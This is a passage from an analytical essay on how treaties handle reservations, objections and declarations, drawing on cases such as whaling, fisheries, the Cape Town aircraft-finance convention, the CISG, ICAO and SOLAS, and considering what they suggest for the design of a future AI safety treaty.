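Von Stein still thought Article VIII could be useful. If only governments that mean to comply will take the trouble to qualify, investors can treat acceptance as a reliable sign of that intent. An AI treaty could use entry conditions in the same way, admitting a state to its testing protocol only after the state had set up an institute with trained staff and legal access to companies' models. Much of the protocol's effect would then come before membership, as states prepared to qualify.

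### Reservations and why states withdraw them

Article VIII attracts governments that are ready to comply, whereas reservations let less prepared governments join on easier terms. In a 2016 study of human rights treaties, Daniel Hill concluded that reservations help governments keep domestic standards low and weaken judges who would uphold international standards. This fits Neumayer's finding that liberal democracies make more reservations, since those countries tend to have strong courts. Even if a state reserves against only one or two provisions, those may be the ones that would have changed its conduct.

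Some governments later withdraw their reservations, although the law rarely forces them to. Political scientists studied nine human rights treaties up to 2014 to find out whether pressure from abroad led to these withdrawals. They counted 597 objections by other parties. The Netherlands, Sweden, Germany, Finland and Norway objected most often, and the usual complaint was that a reservation violated the treaty's spirit or purpose.

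The researchers first modelled which provisions a state would reserve against, and then which of those reservations it would withdraw. Each objection after the first raised the likelihood of withdrawal by about one percentage point, and the effect levelled off after a handful of objections. The expert committees that monitor these treaties seemed to matter more. A state was about 12 percentage points more likely to withdraw a reservation in a year when a committee reviewed its record.

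Pakistan fits the pattern. It joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights with reservations, including one that rejected the authority of the committee that monitors the covenant. Several governments objected to the reservations, Amnesty International and other groups campaigned against them, and Pakistan withdrew the one about the committee in 2011.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the 12-point figure. The researchers say the review variable marks a review in the year of withdrawal. If reservations that a state never withdrew always scored zero on it, the coding itself would produce part of the link. The two-stage model also depends on the assumption that a country's type of legal system affects withdrawals only through its effect on reservations. Simmons and Hopkins criticised von Stein for relying on such assumptions without justifying them.

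Withdrawing a reservation also changes only what a state has promised. Still, the finding suggests an easy addition to a flexible AI treaty. The treaty's conference could review each reservation every two years and ask the government that made it to defend it. This would probably work best on governments that value their standing in the group, and less well on those that made a reservation to protect a military programme.

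### Whaling under objection

Reservations to human rights treaties mostly affect people inside the reserving state. When states share a resource such as whales, a state that exempts itself can use up what the others are trying to save.

The International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling of 1946 lets its commission change hunting rules by a three-quarters majority. A party that objects within 90 days is not bound by the change. In 1982 the commission adopted a moratorium that set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected, and Peru soon withdrew its objection.

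Norway kept its objection. It stopped commercial whaling for a few years, then resumed in 1993 under quotas it set itself. In recent years it has typically killed around 500 minke whales a year. It has stayed in the convention and reports its catches to the commission.

Iceland did not object to the whaling moratorium in time. It left the commission in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation to the moratorium. Because the convention had created an international organisation, the reservation raised the question of whether the commission consented to it. The commission did, by a margin of one vote, but several members still objected. Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

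Japan withdrew its objection in the 1980s, after the United States threatened to cut its access to fish in American waters. It then licensed whaling under another clause of the convention, which allows whaling for research, and sold the meat. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify as research. Japan left the convention in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

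A ban on objections would probably have driven these governments out of the whaling convention. Iceland and Japan were bound by the moratorium without an exemption, and both eventually left. Norway had an exemption and stayed. Three countries are a small sample, but the moratorium did not make any of them give up whaling permanently.

Japan's departure from the International Whaling Commission was not clearly worse for the whales. Japan could no longer rely on the research clause, and it ended its Antarctic hunt and killed fewer whales than before. The moratorium also held up well despite the exemptions, as commercial catches stayed far below their 1970s level. Selection matters here too, since most members that voted for the ban had already stopped whaling or had never done it on a large scale.

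Without a right to object, the founders might also have written a weaker convention. Governments with whaling fleets would probably not have let a majority bind them. They might have insisted on unanimity, and then the moratorium could not have passed in 1982.

### Turbot quotas in the Northwest Atlantic

The fishing grounds off Newfoundland extend beyond Canada's 200-mile zone into international waters. Under a 1978 convention, the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization sets catch limits there and divides them among its members. As in whaling, a member that objects in time is not bound by the decision. From the mid-1980s, the European Community objected to many of its quotas and set larger ones for its fleets, which grew when Spain and Portugal joined in 1986.

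Cod stocks collapsed, and Canada closed its main cod fishery in 1992. The European objections only partly caused the collapse, because Canadian boats had also taken much of the cod inside Canada's own zone. European crews then turned to turbot, also called Greenland halibut.

For 1995 the members set a turbot limit of 27,000 tonnes. In a close vote, they gave Canada 16,300 tonnes and the European Union 3,400. The EU objected and set itself a quota of 18,630 tonnes. If every fleet had then caught its full quota, the catch would have been about 42,200 tonnes, 56 per cent above the limit.

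In March 1995, Canadian officers fired warning shots and seized a Spanish trawler, the *Estai*, in international waters. Spain took Canada to the International Court of Justice. However, ten months before the seizure, Canada had amended its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction to exclude disputes over such fishing measures, and in 1998 the Court ruled that it could not hear the case. Canada had used a right to vary its obligations to avoid a court ruling, just as the Spanish side had used such a right to catch more fish.

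Canada and the EU settled in April 1995. The EU received a larger share than under the original decision, and both sides agreed to put an independent observer on every vessel. Downs and colleagues cite a press report that called enforcement, with close verification and stiff fines, the key to the accord. They also note that compliance had been poor under eleven fisheries commissions with weak enforcement, even among rich states that could have monitored their fleets. Each government saw little point in restraining its own boats while others ignored the rules.

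If the convention had banned objections, the EU would probably have neither accepted 3,400 tonnes nor left the organisation. Its share of other stocks was one reason to stay, but it could have threatened to leave, and its vessel owners could have registered their boats in countries outside the organisation, as some already did. The two sides would probably have reached a compromise much like the April settlement, but before any shots were fired. A catch measured in tonnes is easy to divide between rivals, unlike the zero quota that the whaling nations faced.

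The members later kept the right to object but made it harder to use. Under a revised convention in force since 2017, an objecting party must explain its reasons and say what it will do instead, and a panel can review the objection. The same procedure would suit an AI treaty that updates its list of dangerous capabilities by tacit acceptance. A government could still refuse a new entry, but it would have to describe its alternative safeguards to the other parties.

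### What 224 evaluations found

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) covers treaties across many fields. The ten-year project searched 11 databases and 24,096 records, according to the lead researcher's account for Democracy Without Borders. The team found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effect and statistically combined the results of the 82 better ones.

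Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects governments intended. Treaties that worked seemed to do so through social pressure and shared norms rather than slower legal processes. Enforcement was the only feature negotiators could choose that showed potential to make treaties in other fields work better. In their policy brief *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman likewise wrote that enforcement "could lead to" more effective treaties.

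This supports Downs and colleagues' argument, but the evidence has weaknesses. A combined analysis inherits the selection problems of the studies in it. Researchers argued for years over one article of the IMF agreement, so the findings for dozens of other treaties are unlikely to be more secure. Selection can also make a treaty look less effective than it is. Governments may write treaties on torture or war crimes because conditions are getting worse, and a simple comparison would then make those treaties look useless.

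The studies also cover a tiny share of the more than 250,000 existing treaties, and researchers tend to choose subjects with good data. Tariffs are easier to count than wars or accidents that never happened, so a treaty that prevented a single AI disaster might not show up in such data. And a study that finds no clear effect may have been too small to detect a modest one.

Trade and finance agreements often have means of enforcement, but they also give members direct gains from access to markets and credit, which may explain part of enforcement's apparent effect. Even within one field, governments may agree to enforcement only where they already expect to comply, which would make it look more effective than it is. They may also add it where cheating is most tempting, which would make it look less effective than it is.

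The result suggests that negotiators should spend as much effort on what happens after a breach as on who may opt out. Downs and colleagues suspected that the most effective enforcement would often come from individual states rather than a central body. One example is the American threat that led Japan to withdraw its whaling objection, though Japan then used another clause to keep whaling. For AI, the closest equivalent would be a chip-exporting state cutting off supplies to a party caught breaking a duty it had accepted, though this would have the same limits as withholding chips from non-parties.

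## What commercial-law conventions show

Trade and finance treaties had the best record in Hoffman and colleagues' review. Several commercial treaties give governments a formal list of options. Some of these treaties have well over a hundred members, while others have hardly any, so comparing them can show how much the options contribute to membership.

Most of these treaties are private-law conventions. Goode (2016), in *Private Commercial Law Conventions and Public and Private International Law*, explains that only states are parties to such conventions, but the rules mainly concern the rights and duties of private parties. For the most part, a state's only obligation is to make the rules part of its domestic law. If a German factory sells a faulty machine to a Chinese buyer, for example, the court uses a sales convention to decide what the buyer can claim. Lawyers often call these treaties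 uniform-law conventions because they unify private law, though many let states choose between different rules.

To comply with a commercial-law convention, a country first has to put it into law. Its judges and officials then have to apply the convention when a firm relies on it, sometimes against a well-known local company.

### The Cape Town Convention and its declarations

Airlines lease many of their aircraft and buy others with borrowed money. If an airline stops paying, the lessor or lender wants the aircraft back, wherever it is. Honert, in *Should States be Monopolizing International Treaty Law?*, describes how a financier's rights used to depend on the law of the country where the equipment was located, which nobody could know when signing the contract. This uncertainty made finance expensive and hard to obtain. In 1988 Canada proposed a treaty to UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental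 organisation in Rome that drafts private-law rules. Other international bodies had already studied the problem, but clashes between common-law and civil-law systems had kept them from solving it.

Governments adopted the Convention on International Interests in Mobile Equipment in Cape Town in 2001. It lets financiers record their claims in an international registry and sets how competing claims rank. Separate protocols adapt these rules to each kind of equipment, starting with the Aircraft Protocol, adopted the same day.

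Legal systems clashed again during the negotiations. Some countries let a lender take back an aircraft without asking a court, while others regard this as unacceptable. According to UNIDROIT's *Declarations Memorandum* (2022), a guide for governments, many people considered these remedies crucial to cheaper finance, but some states might have rejected the treaty because of them. Negotiators therefore let each state settle such points by declaration.

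| Type of declaration | If a state makes none | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | The provision does not apply | Aircraft Protocol, Article X (fast court orders), Article XI (insolvency), Article XIII (removing an aircraft from the national register and exporting it) |
| Opt-out | The provision applies | Convention, Article 13 (court orders before a final judgment), Article 50 (purely domestic transactions) |
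| Compulsory | UNIDROIT cannot accept the state's ratification of the protocol | Convention, Article 54(2) (whether financiers need a court's permission to use certain remedies) |
| About the state's own law | Local claims get no special priority | Convention, Article 39 (claims that rank ahead of a registered financier, such as unpaid wages) |

Because the declaration is compulsory, a government must decide a question it might prefer to leave open. A financier can then look up the answer instead of guessing what the government's silence means.

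Article 56 of the Convention and Article XXXII of the Protocol prohibit all reservations and allow only the listed declarations. Negotiators also limited the choices within some options. For an airline's insolvency, for example, a state may choose Alternative A, Alternative B or neither, in which case its own insolvency law continues to apply. Under Alternative A, the airline or its administrator gets a waiting period in which to make up missed payments and promise to keep to the contract. If it does not, the financier may take the aircraft, and no court may delay this or change the terms. Alternative B gives the court more discretion.

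A state must accept the whole of an alternative and may not combine parts of the two. If Alternative A had five elements and states could accept or refuse each one separately, financiers might face 32 versions of it. Under the actual rule, they have to learn only three cases and the length of the waiting period each state sets.

Even this system can leave gaps in jurisdiction. The *Memorandum* warns that a state could keep Article 13, which lets courts issue early orders, but exclude Article 43, which determines which courts may issue them. An AI treaty with optional duties would need checks to prevent similar gaps. For example, a state should not be able to accept outside evaluation of models but exclude the article that gives evaluators access.

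Parties to the same convention have very different commitments. UNIDROIT's table of declarations, *Cape Town Convention and Aircraft Protocol* (2025), has one entry for Belarus, 11 for India and 16 for China. The count doesn't measure how much a state has promised, because a declaration may accept a demanding rule or exclude one.

### What a qualifying declaration is worth

Many governments have export credit agencies, which lend to foreign buyers of domestic products or guarantee their loans. To avoid undercutting one another, governments have agreed on minimum fees for this support. For aircraft, the OECD's *Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits* (2026) allows a discount of up to 10 per cent on the minimum fee when the airline is in a country on the "Cape Town List". The Aviation Working Group (2019), an industry body, described the same maximum in its summary of the 2011 rules.

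To be on the list, a country must be a party to the Convention, have made certain "qualifying declarations", and have put its commitments into national law. The most important declaration is the one accepting Alternative A with a waiting period of no more than 60 days.

Suppose an export credit agency guarantees a $50 million aircraft loan. The fee depends on how risky the airline is. The table uses the base rates in the rules for a fee paid upfront.

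| Airline's credit rating | Base fee | Fee in dollars | Saving from a full 10 per cent discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA to BBB- | 4.98% | $2,490,000 | $249,000 |
| B+ | 7.49% | $3,745,000 | $374,500 |
| CC to C | 11.03% | $5,515,000 | $551,500 |

Actual fees differ because the OECD resets the base rates every year and adds a surcharge that follows market prices. The surcharge can at most double the base fee. If it did, the B+ airline would save $749,000. The airline can also pay the fee as a yearly charge on the loan. At the base rate, that charge would fall from 1.33 to about 1.2 per cent, saving roughly $66,500 in the first year.

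Private financiers may offer a larger reward, since they care about how long repossession takes. Suppose, using invented figures, that an aircraft earns $400,000 a month in rent and the airline has a 5 per cent chance of failing in any year. If the lessor gets the aircraft back two months after the airline fails, it loses $800,000, or $40,000 a year on average. If a court holds the aircraft for a year, the average loss rises to $240,000. A lessor in a competitive market could then lower the yearly rent by up to $200,000 for an airline in a country where it trusts the two-month limit. A country's declaration would therefore be worth little if lessors did not believe it.

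The official discount also depends on whether a country has implemented its declarations. A government that proposes a country for the list must submit an analysis of that country's law and a questionnaire completed by a local law firm. The firm must disclose whether it works on deals that would benefit from the discount. Other participating governments have 20 working days to object. If the governments still disagree after another 30 working days, the chair makes a recommendation reflecting the majority view, if there is one, and they must accept it. A single government therefore cannot block the decision, unlike in the talks on autonomous weapons.

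The same procedure applies to removing a country that has broken its commitments. Removal raises the fee only for later aircraft, so the country's airlines don't pay more on their existing loans.

OECD's *Cape Town List* (2018) shows that the condition on implementation has some force. It recorded Afghanistan as having made the qualifying declarations, but marked its implementation "Not Confirmed". Goode had remarked that Afghanistan was one of the first states to ratify, in the middle of a war. Even so, it had evidently not convinced other governments that the promised rights existed in Afghan law.

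### Four protocols, one design

UNIDROIT's *Implementation and status of the Cape Town Convention and the Aircraft Protocol* (2026) counted 87 states in the Aircraft Protocol in April 2026. By then the Convention also had protocols for railway rolling stock, space equipment such as satellites, and mining, agricultural and construction machines. All four protocols let states make choices by declaration, but only the Aircraft Protocol has attracted many members.

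| Protocol | Opened for signature | In force | States that had joined by the first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | November 2001 | March 2006 | 87 |
| Rail | February 2007 | March 2024 | 7 |
| Space | March 2012 | No | 1 |
| Mining, agricultural and construction equipment | November 2019 | No | 1 |

The Aircraft Protocol has gained about 3.6 states a year and the Rail Protocol about 0.4. Paraguay, the single state in the last two rows, joined the rail, space and machinery protocols on the same day in November 2024, so its membership is weak evidence of the appeal of any one of them.

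Declarations cannot explain this difference, because all four protocols allow them. The Aircraft Protocol might still have gained far fewer members without declarations, but allowing them was not enough to make the other three popular.

The export-credit discount is one possible explanation, because for years only aircraft had it. UNIDROIT's *Implementation and status of the Luxembourg Rail Protocol* (2026) reports that in August 2025 South Africa's export credit insurer announced a discount of up to 20 per cent on its risk premium for rolling stock, provided the buyer or lessee is in a state where the protocol is in force. In June 2026 export credit agencies from OECD countries heard an appeal to extend the aircraft discount to trains, according to *Archive 2026* (2026), the news page of the Rail Working Group, an industry group. If the agencies agree, researchers could compare how quickly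 states join the Rail Protocol before and after the change, using the machinery protocol as a rough control.

Another explanation is that aircraft cross borders constantly, while most trains stay in one country or a small region. A lender to a national railway can usually tell which country's courts would hear a dispute. Mining machines also cross borders less often than airliners. Satellites raise different problems, since a lender can't physically repossess one in orbit.

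The aviation industry also campaigned for its treaty. The Aviation Working Group, which has 50 members and co-chairs from Airbus and Boeing, helps governments join the treaty and make the qualifying declarations. The space industry has been less supportive. UNIDROIT's *Implementation and status of the Space Protocol* (2026) reports that the commission preparing the satellite registry shifted its work in 2017 to reassessing industry participation, which it considered a key factor in gaining support. A new group took up the task in 2026.

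Administrative obstacles have slowed the machinery protocol. It needs five ratifications and a working registry, and its preparatory commission signed a contract with a registry operator only in December 2025. EU members cannot ratify before the EU does. According to UNIDROIT's *Implementation and status of the Protocol on Matters specific to Mining, Agricultural* (2026), the European Commission wants at least one member state to sign before it will consider ratification.

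Four protocols are too few to separate these explanations, because aircraft had a discount, constant cross-border movement and a well-organised industry at the same time. I give most weight to the treaty's practical value to its users, but the discount may also have played a large role.

### India's declarations and the Go First insolvency

India joined the Convention and the Aircraft Protocol in 2008. It chose Alternative A with a two-month waiting period and accepted the article on removing aircraft from the register. But its parliament passed no law giving the treaty priority over conflicting statutes. The Insolvency and Bankruptcy Code of 2016 then created a conflict by stopping creditors from recovering property that an insolvent company is using. In 2018 the aviation ministry published a draft law to fix the problem, partly so that Indian airlines could get the export-credit discount,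 but the draft stalled.

Go First, an Indian low-cost airline, filed for insolvency in May 2023 and blamed faulty engines. On 10 May a tribunal accepted the case and froze creditors' claims. Lessors asked the aviation regulator to deregister their aircraft so they could fly them out, but the regulator held back because of the freeze. Under India's declaration, the waiting period would have ended around 10 July.

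In October the government exempted aircraft from such freezes, but the parties argued over whether the exemption covered a case that had already begun. The Delhi High Court ordered the regulator to deregister 54 aircraft on 26 April 2024, about nine and a half months after the waiting period would have ended. At an assumed rent of $350,000 a month for each aircraft, the rent for that period comes to roughly $180 million, before subtracting anything the lessors recovered from the airline.

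The Aviation Working Group publishes an index of how well countries comply with the Convention, and it lowered India's rating after the insolvency. In 2025 India passed the Protection of Interests in Aircraft Objects Act, which gives the Convention the force of law and priority over conflicting statutes. The group then raised the rating.

The index needs careful reading because the group represents manufacturers, lessors and banks. Besides Airbus and Boeing, its board includes people from General Electric Aerospace, Air Lease Corporation, Standard Chartered and Embraer. UNIDROIT reports that the group also consulted the Indian government about the act and published a white paper on how to interpret it, so it advises governments on laws it later scores. Financiers are well placed to notice when the treaty fails, since it exists largely to protect them, but their index is not designed to measure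 how unpaid staff or stranded passengers fare. India's higher rating also reflects a better law, and only another airline failure will show whether courts and officials apply it promptly.

Durkee notes in *The Business Of Treaties* that no international law regulates how businesses take part in making treaties. Businesses' expertise can lead to better or more ambitious texts, but they can also obstruct agreement or seek side deals. Negotiators of an AI treaty would need technical help from AI companies. Those companies would have more reason to weaken the rules than aircraft financiers had, because an AI treaty would restrict them, while the aircraft treaty protected the financiers' claims.

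The United States joined the Aircraft Protocol without choosing either insolvency alternative, because its own bankruptcy code already gave aircraft financiers similar rights after 60 days. India, by contrast, went years without a law to secure the rights it had promised. The American case is a clear example of a selection effect, since the treaty did not create the protection that financiers have there.

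### A sales convention that firms can exclude

The United Nations Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods (CISG) dates from 1980 and took effect in 1988. Nearly 100 states have joined, including the United States, China and Germany, though Britain and India have not. It covers how firms in different countries form sales contracts and what they owe each other. Article 98 prohibits all reservations except those expressly allowed in Articles 92 to 96.

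| Article | What a state may declare | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 92 | It excludes the part on making a contract, or the part on the duties of buyer and seller | Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden excluded the first of these parts |
| 93 | The convention covers only some of its territorial units | Canada, which later extended it to the whole country |
| 94 | It keeps closely related rules that it shares with other states | The Nordic countries, for trade among themselves |
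| 95 | The convention does not apply merely because conflict-of-laws rules point to that state's law | The United States, China and Singapore |
| 96 | Its requirement that contracts be in writing still applies | China, Russia and Argentina |

The Nordic exclusion shows how an option can burden the firms of the state that uses it. If a Danish seller and a German buyer disagreed about whether their letters had created a contract, a court first had to work out which country's law decided that question, even though the convention governed the goods and the payment. All four countries gave up the exclusion, with effect between 2012 and 2014.

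China withdrew its declaration on written contracts in 2013. Its 1999 contract law had already dropped the general requirement that contracts be in writing, so the declaration mostly confused foreign firms. These governments had little reason to keep their exceptions once domestic law or opinion had changed. Even so, the Nordic countries took more than twenty years to abandon an exception that chiefly inconvenienced their own traders. By contrast, reviews by expert committees seemed to encourage withdrawal of the human rights reservations discussed earlier.

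Firms have a much broader choice than states. Under Article 6, the buyer and seller can exclude the whole convention or change almost any of its rules. In a survey published in 2006, the lawyer Martin Koehler found that about 71 per cent of the American lawyers who answered and 73 per cent of the German ones generally excluded it. Many lawyers prefer a national law they already know.

The survey was small and voluntary, and it recorded lawyers' habits rather than counting contracts. Many firms trade by email or on standard order forms without consulting a lawyer, and the convention applies to them by default if they don't choose another law. The convention is therefore probably used more than Koehler's figures suggest. Still, membership is clearly a poor guide to how often a convention governs transactions. The convention was also easier for governments to accept because firms that disliked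 its rules could exclude them.

### When options attract few members

An earlier attempt to unify sales law also offered choices but was much less successful. Two conventions signed at The Hague in 1964 covered the making of sales contracts and the duties of buyers and sellers. They allowed several reservations, and Britain used one that applied the rules only if the contracting firms chose them. British firms hardly ever did. Only nine states joined the convention on buyers' and sellers' duties.

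Western European countries had dominated the drafting of the 1964 Hague sales conventions, and many developing and socialist countries thought the result did little to reflect their interests. A United Nations commission with members from every region then prepared the CISG, and 62 states attended the conference that adopted it. Wider participation in the drafting probably persuaded more states to join than the reservations it allowed did.

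In the Rotterdam Rules of 2008, a convention on carrying goods by sea, the chapters on court jurisdiction and arbitration bind only states that opt in. By the end of 2019, five states had ratified the convention, which needs 20 to take effect. Durkee includes it, along with the Cape Town Convention, among treaties in which businesses took a large part, so neither optional chapters nor business involvement guarantees that states will join.

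The optional chapters removed one dispute, but states and shipping interests also disagreed about the compulsory parts, including the carrier's liability and large shippers' freedom to negotiate their own terms. Most trading nations already applied older conventions on the same subject and could keep doing so. An option can bring in a reluctant government only if it covers the clause that government objects to and the rest of the treaty is better than what it already has.

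The New York Convention of 1958 gained far more members, now more than 170 states, while offering them fewer choices. It requires courts to enforce arbitration awards made abroad, with limited exceptions. Article I lets a state make two reservations. One limits the duty to awards made in other member states, and the other limits it to disputes that the state's own law regards as commercial.

The reservation that limits the convention to awards made in other member states matters less as membership grows. When 30 states belonged, a government that used it could refuse to apply the convention to awards from more than 100 countries. Now it affects awards from fewer than 30. The reservation also gave outsiders a reason to join, because membership made awards from their territory enforceable in the states that had made the reservation. Few reservations to safety duties would have these effects.

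| Treaty | Choices for states | States that joined |
|---|---|---|
| New York Convention, 1958 | Two narrow reservations | More than 170 |
| Hague convention on sales duties, 1964 | Several reservations | Nine |
| CISG, 1980 | Declarations under five articles | Nearly 100 |
| Aircraft Protocol, 2001 | Many declarations, one of them compulsory | 87 |
| Rotterdam Rules, 2008 | Two opt-in chapters and a few other declarations | Five by 2019 |

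The table provides no evidence that more choice leads to more members, but it cannot rule out an effect because the treaties differ in age and subject. The more successful treaties offered firms something they could not easily get from national law alone, such as an arbitration award that foreign courts would enforce.

### Who pays when a state declines an option

Aircraft finance is unusual because the country that declines an option bears much of the cost. If it rejects Alternative A, financiers expect longer delays and charge its airlines more, and passengers may pay part of the difference. In return, its courts can keep aircraft flying while they try to rescue an airline, which may help employees and other creditors.

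Suppose declining the option is worth 5 to local employees and creditors but adds 8 to foreign financiers' expected losses. If the financiers can raise their prices by 8, declining leaves the country 3 worse off, so its government has a reason to accept. If they cannot raise their prices, the country gains 5 and the financiers bear the 8. The government then has a reason to decline, even though doing so still causes a combined loss of 3.

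A broken promise can shift costs in the same way. Lessors who had trusted India's declaration set their rents accordingly. They could not later charge Go First for a risk they had not expected, so they could only charge the next Indian airline more. A state that openly declines Alternative A at least lets financiers price the risk in advance.

Some AI rules could work like those for aircraft finance. Suppose a treaty offered a common format for safety-test reports, and regulators in participating states agreed to accept one another's reports. A government that declined to join would mainly burden its own companies, which would have to repeat tests for each foreign market. But if the same government required no safety tests, most of the people put at risk abroad would have no contract with the developer through which to charge for that risk.

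## How aviation, shipping, vehicle and health rules handle national differences

Aircraft, ships, cars and infections can also harm foreigners who have no contract with whoever caused the danger. Governments have agreed on detailed international rules for all four. These rules resemble AI safety standards more closely than sales law does, because they cover equipment, tests, inspectors and incident reports, and experts revise them often. In all four regimes, a state normally has to follow a new rule unless it opts out.

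| Regime | How a state departs from a new rule | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | It notifies a difference between its own practice and the standard | 60 days after adoption of an amendment |
| Shipping | It objects to the amendment | Usually one to two years |
| Vehicles | It notifies its disagreement, or that it will not apply the regulation | Six months |
| Health | It rejects the amendment or enters a reservation | Ten months, formerly 18 |

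### Notified differences in aviation

The Chicago Convention of 1944 created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that now has 193 member states. Its 36-member Council adopts safety standards by a two-thirds vote. A standard takes effect unless a majority of all member states register their disapproval.

A single state can still depart from a standard under Article 38 of ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000) if it finds the standard impracticable or considers a different rule necessary. It doesn't need permission, but it must notify ICAO of the difference immediately, and ICAO tells the other members.

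Under Article 33, states must recognise a foreign pilot's licence or aircraft certificate only if the requirements behind it are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum. This penalises differences below the standard but leaves states free to exceed it. For example, ICAO's standard bars pilots aged 65 or over from flying airliners on international commercial routes. If a state lets them continue until 67 and notifies the difference, a 66-year-old captain can fly at home but needs permission from each foreign state he enters. A state that retires its pilots at 60 has no such problem, but it can't turn away a foreign captain of 63 because its own rule is stricter.

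Under Article 12, countries cannot vary ICAO's rules of the air over the high seas. Two aircraft that meet over the Atlantic have to follow the same rule about which one gives way, and no government has territory there where it could apply its own rule.

The weak point of Article 38 is that a state can depart from a standard without telling anyone. ICAO's auditors have long found that many states have no working procedure for identifying and reporting differences. The annexes to the convention contain about 12,000 standards and recommended practices, so a small aviation ministry would need several specialists to compare them with national law. No global count of unreported differences seems to exist, and producing one would require the same comparison for every member. When a state reports no differences, other governments cannot tell whether it meets the standards or has never checked.

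### Aviation audits and lost market access

ICAO began compulsory audits in 1999, partly to fill this gap. Auditors ask each state several hundred questions about its laws, its inspectors and how it deals with safety problems. A state's score is the share of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer.

ICAO reported an average score of 68.67 per cent for its 2022 to 2024 audits, and only 56.05 per cent for accident investigation. For 2025, ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* put the average at 69 per cent, while Aviación al Día gave 69.8. Countries were weakest that year at resolving known safety problems, keeping enough qualified staff and carrying out regular inspections. Much of the departure from ICAO's standards therefore seems to come from a lack of capacity, which a right to opt out would not fix.

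The scores measure a government's ability to supervise aviation, not the share of flights that meet the standards. A simple average gives a state with three airliners the same weight as one with thousands, so the typical passenger probably flies under supervision that scores above 69 per cent.

Audits can lead to improvement. Nigeria's score rose from 70.12 per cent in 2023 to 91.45 per cent after an ICAO visit in April 2026, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria*. But such visits concentrate on problems the state says it has fixed, so they are better at confirming progress than at finding new faults.

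Poor audit results have the most force when other governments act on them. After an audit in 2015, ICAO published a serious safety concern about Thailand, whose regulator had not properly vetted its airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai carriers from adding flights. The United States, which runs its own assessments of foreign regulators, downgraded Thailand's rating that December, barring its airlines from starting new services to the United States. Thailand reorganised its regulator and re-examined its airlines. ICAO lifted its warning in 2017, but the United States restored the higher rating only in 2025. The pressure came from individual governments that controlled access to their own airports, and no treaty body imposed a fine.

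Article 33 also limits this pressure. After a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979, the United States barred foreign DC-10s from its airspace and kept the ban even after European authorities had inspected theirs and cleared them to fly. In 1981 an American appeals court ruled that the ban had violated Article 33, because the government had not found that the foreign requirements fell below ICAO's minimum. Recognition protects careful states from arbitrary foreign bans, but it can delay other states from acting on well-founded safety concerns.

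Neither formal notices of national differences nor audit scores revealed the problem with the Boeing 737 MAX. American regulators had certified the aircraft after leaving much of the checking to Boeing, and ICAO had rated American oversight highly. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft within about a day of the second crash, and most other major aviation authorities did so before the United States. European regulators then reviewed the redesign themselves instead of relying on the American approval. The case shows that relying on a dominant company's home regulator can be risky even when that regulator scores well in audits.

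### Tacit acceptance in ship safety

Governments adopted the first International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) in 1914, after the *Titanic* sank. It covers subjects such as hull design, fire protection, lifeboats and radio. Under the 1960 version, an amendment could take effect only after two-thirds of the parties formally accepted it. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, and none came into force.

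The current convention, from 1974, reversed the procedure for most of its technical rules. Under Article VIII, an amendment normally goes through five steps.

1. A committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN shipping agency, adopts the amendment. All parties to SOLAS may take part, and two-thirds of those present and voting must agree.
2. The IMO sends the text to every party. They have two years to object, unless the committee sets a shorter period of at least one year.
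3. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's gross tonnage.
4. If it survives, it enters into force six months later for every party that did not object.
5. A party that missed its chance to object, or chose not to, can still give notice before that date and delay the rule for itself, usually by up to a year.

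Both blocking thresholds appear in South Africa's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951*, which reproduces the convention. The tonnage threshold means a few governments could block a rule that more than 160 other parties supported. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register roughly 45 per cent of the world's tonnage, mostly for foreign owners, so they would need only one more large registry to do this. The threshold also has a practical purpose, since a rule would not achieve much if the governments that register half the world's fleet rejected it.

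Objections to amendments tend to matter less over time. According to the text in i-law, a legal database, a state that joins SOLAS after an amendment joins the amended version. Only states that were already parties can keep the old rule, and they can withdraw their objections at any time.

SOLAS also allows a government to let a ship carry different equipment from what the convention requires if trials or other evidence show that it works at least as well. The government must send the details to the IMO, which circulates them to the other parties. This lets shipbuilders adopt a better lifeboat before the committee rewrites the rule. However, the government that approves the substitute may also be competing for the shipowner's business.

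The SOLAS convention has about 170 parties, whose fleets make up around 99 per cent of world tonnage. To enter into force, it needed 25 states with half the world's tonnage, and the *SOLAS Protocol (1978)* needed 15 states with the same share. These conditions measured the regulated activity as well as the number of members, so a group of states without ships could not have brought either treaty into force. But high coverage does not prove compliance. Registries earn fees from shipowners, and some owners prefer a registry that makes few checks.

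### Inspecting ships in foreign ports

Governments deal with lax registries by inspecting foreign ships in their own ports. Inspectors must normally accept a valid safety certificate, but if they have clear grounds to believe that the ship or its equipment does not match the certificate, they can examine the ship further and detain it until the owner makes it safe.

Ships from states outside the convention are also subject to these checks. The 1978 protocol requires its parties to apply the rules to ships from non-parties as far as necessary to ensure that they get no more favourable treatment. A state that refuses to join can still let its ships ignore SOLAS in its own waters, but they must meet the convention's requirements in Rotterdam or Singapore. Like the Montreal Protocol's trade measures, the rule reduces the benefit of staying out, though it applies to individual ships instead of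 a whole country's trade.

European maritime authorities agreed in 1982 to coordinate their ship inspections under the Paris Memorandum, and Canada joined in 1994. The members rate each registry by how often they detain its ships. Inspectors examine high-risk ships about every six months, ordinary ones about once a year and low-risk ones every two to three years. In recent years they have detained ships in about 4 per cent of inspections. Inspectors pick out the ships they expect to be worse, so this figure doesn't measure the share of all ships at sea that are dangerous.

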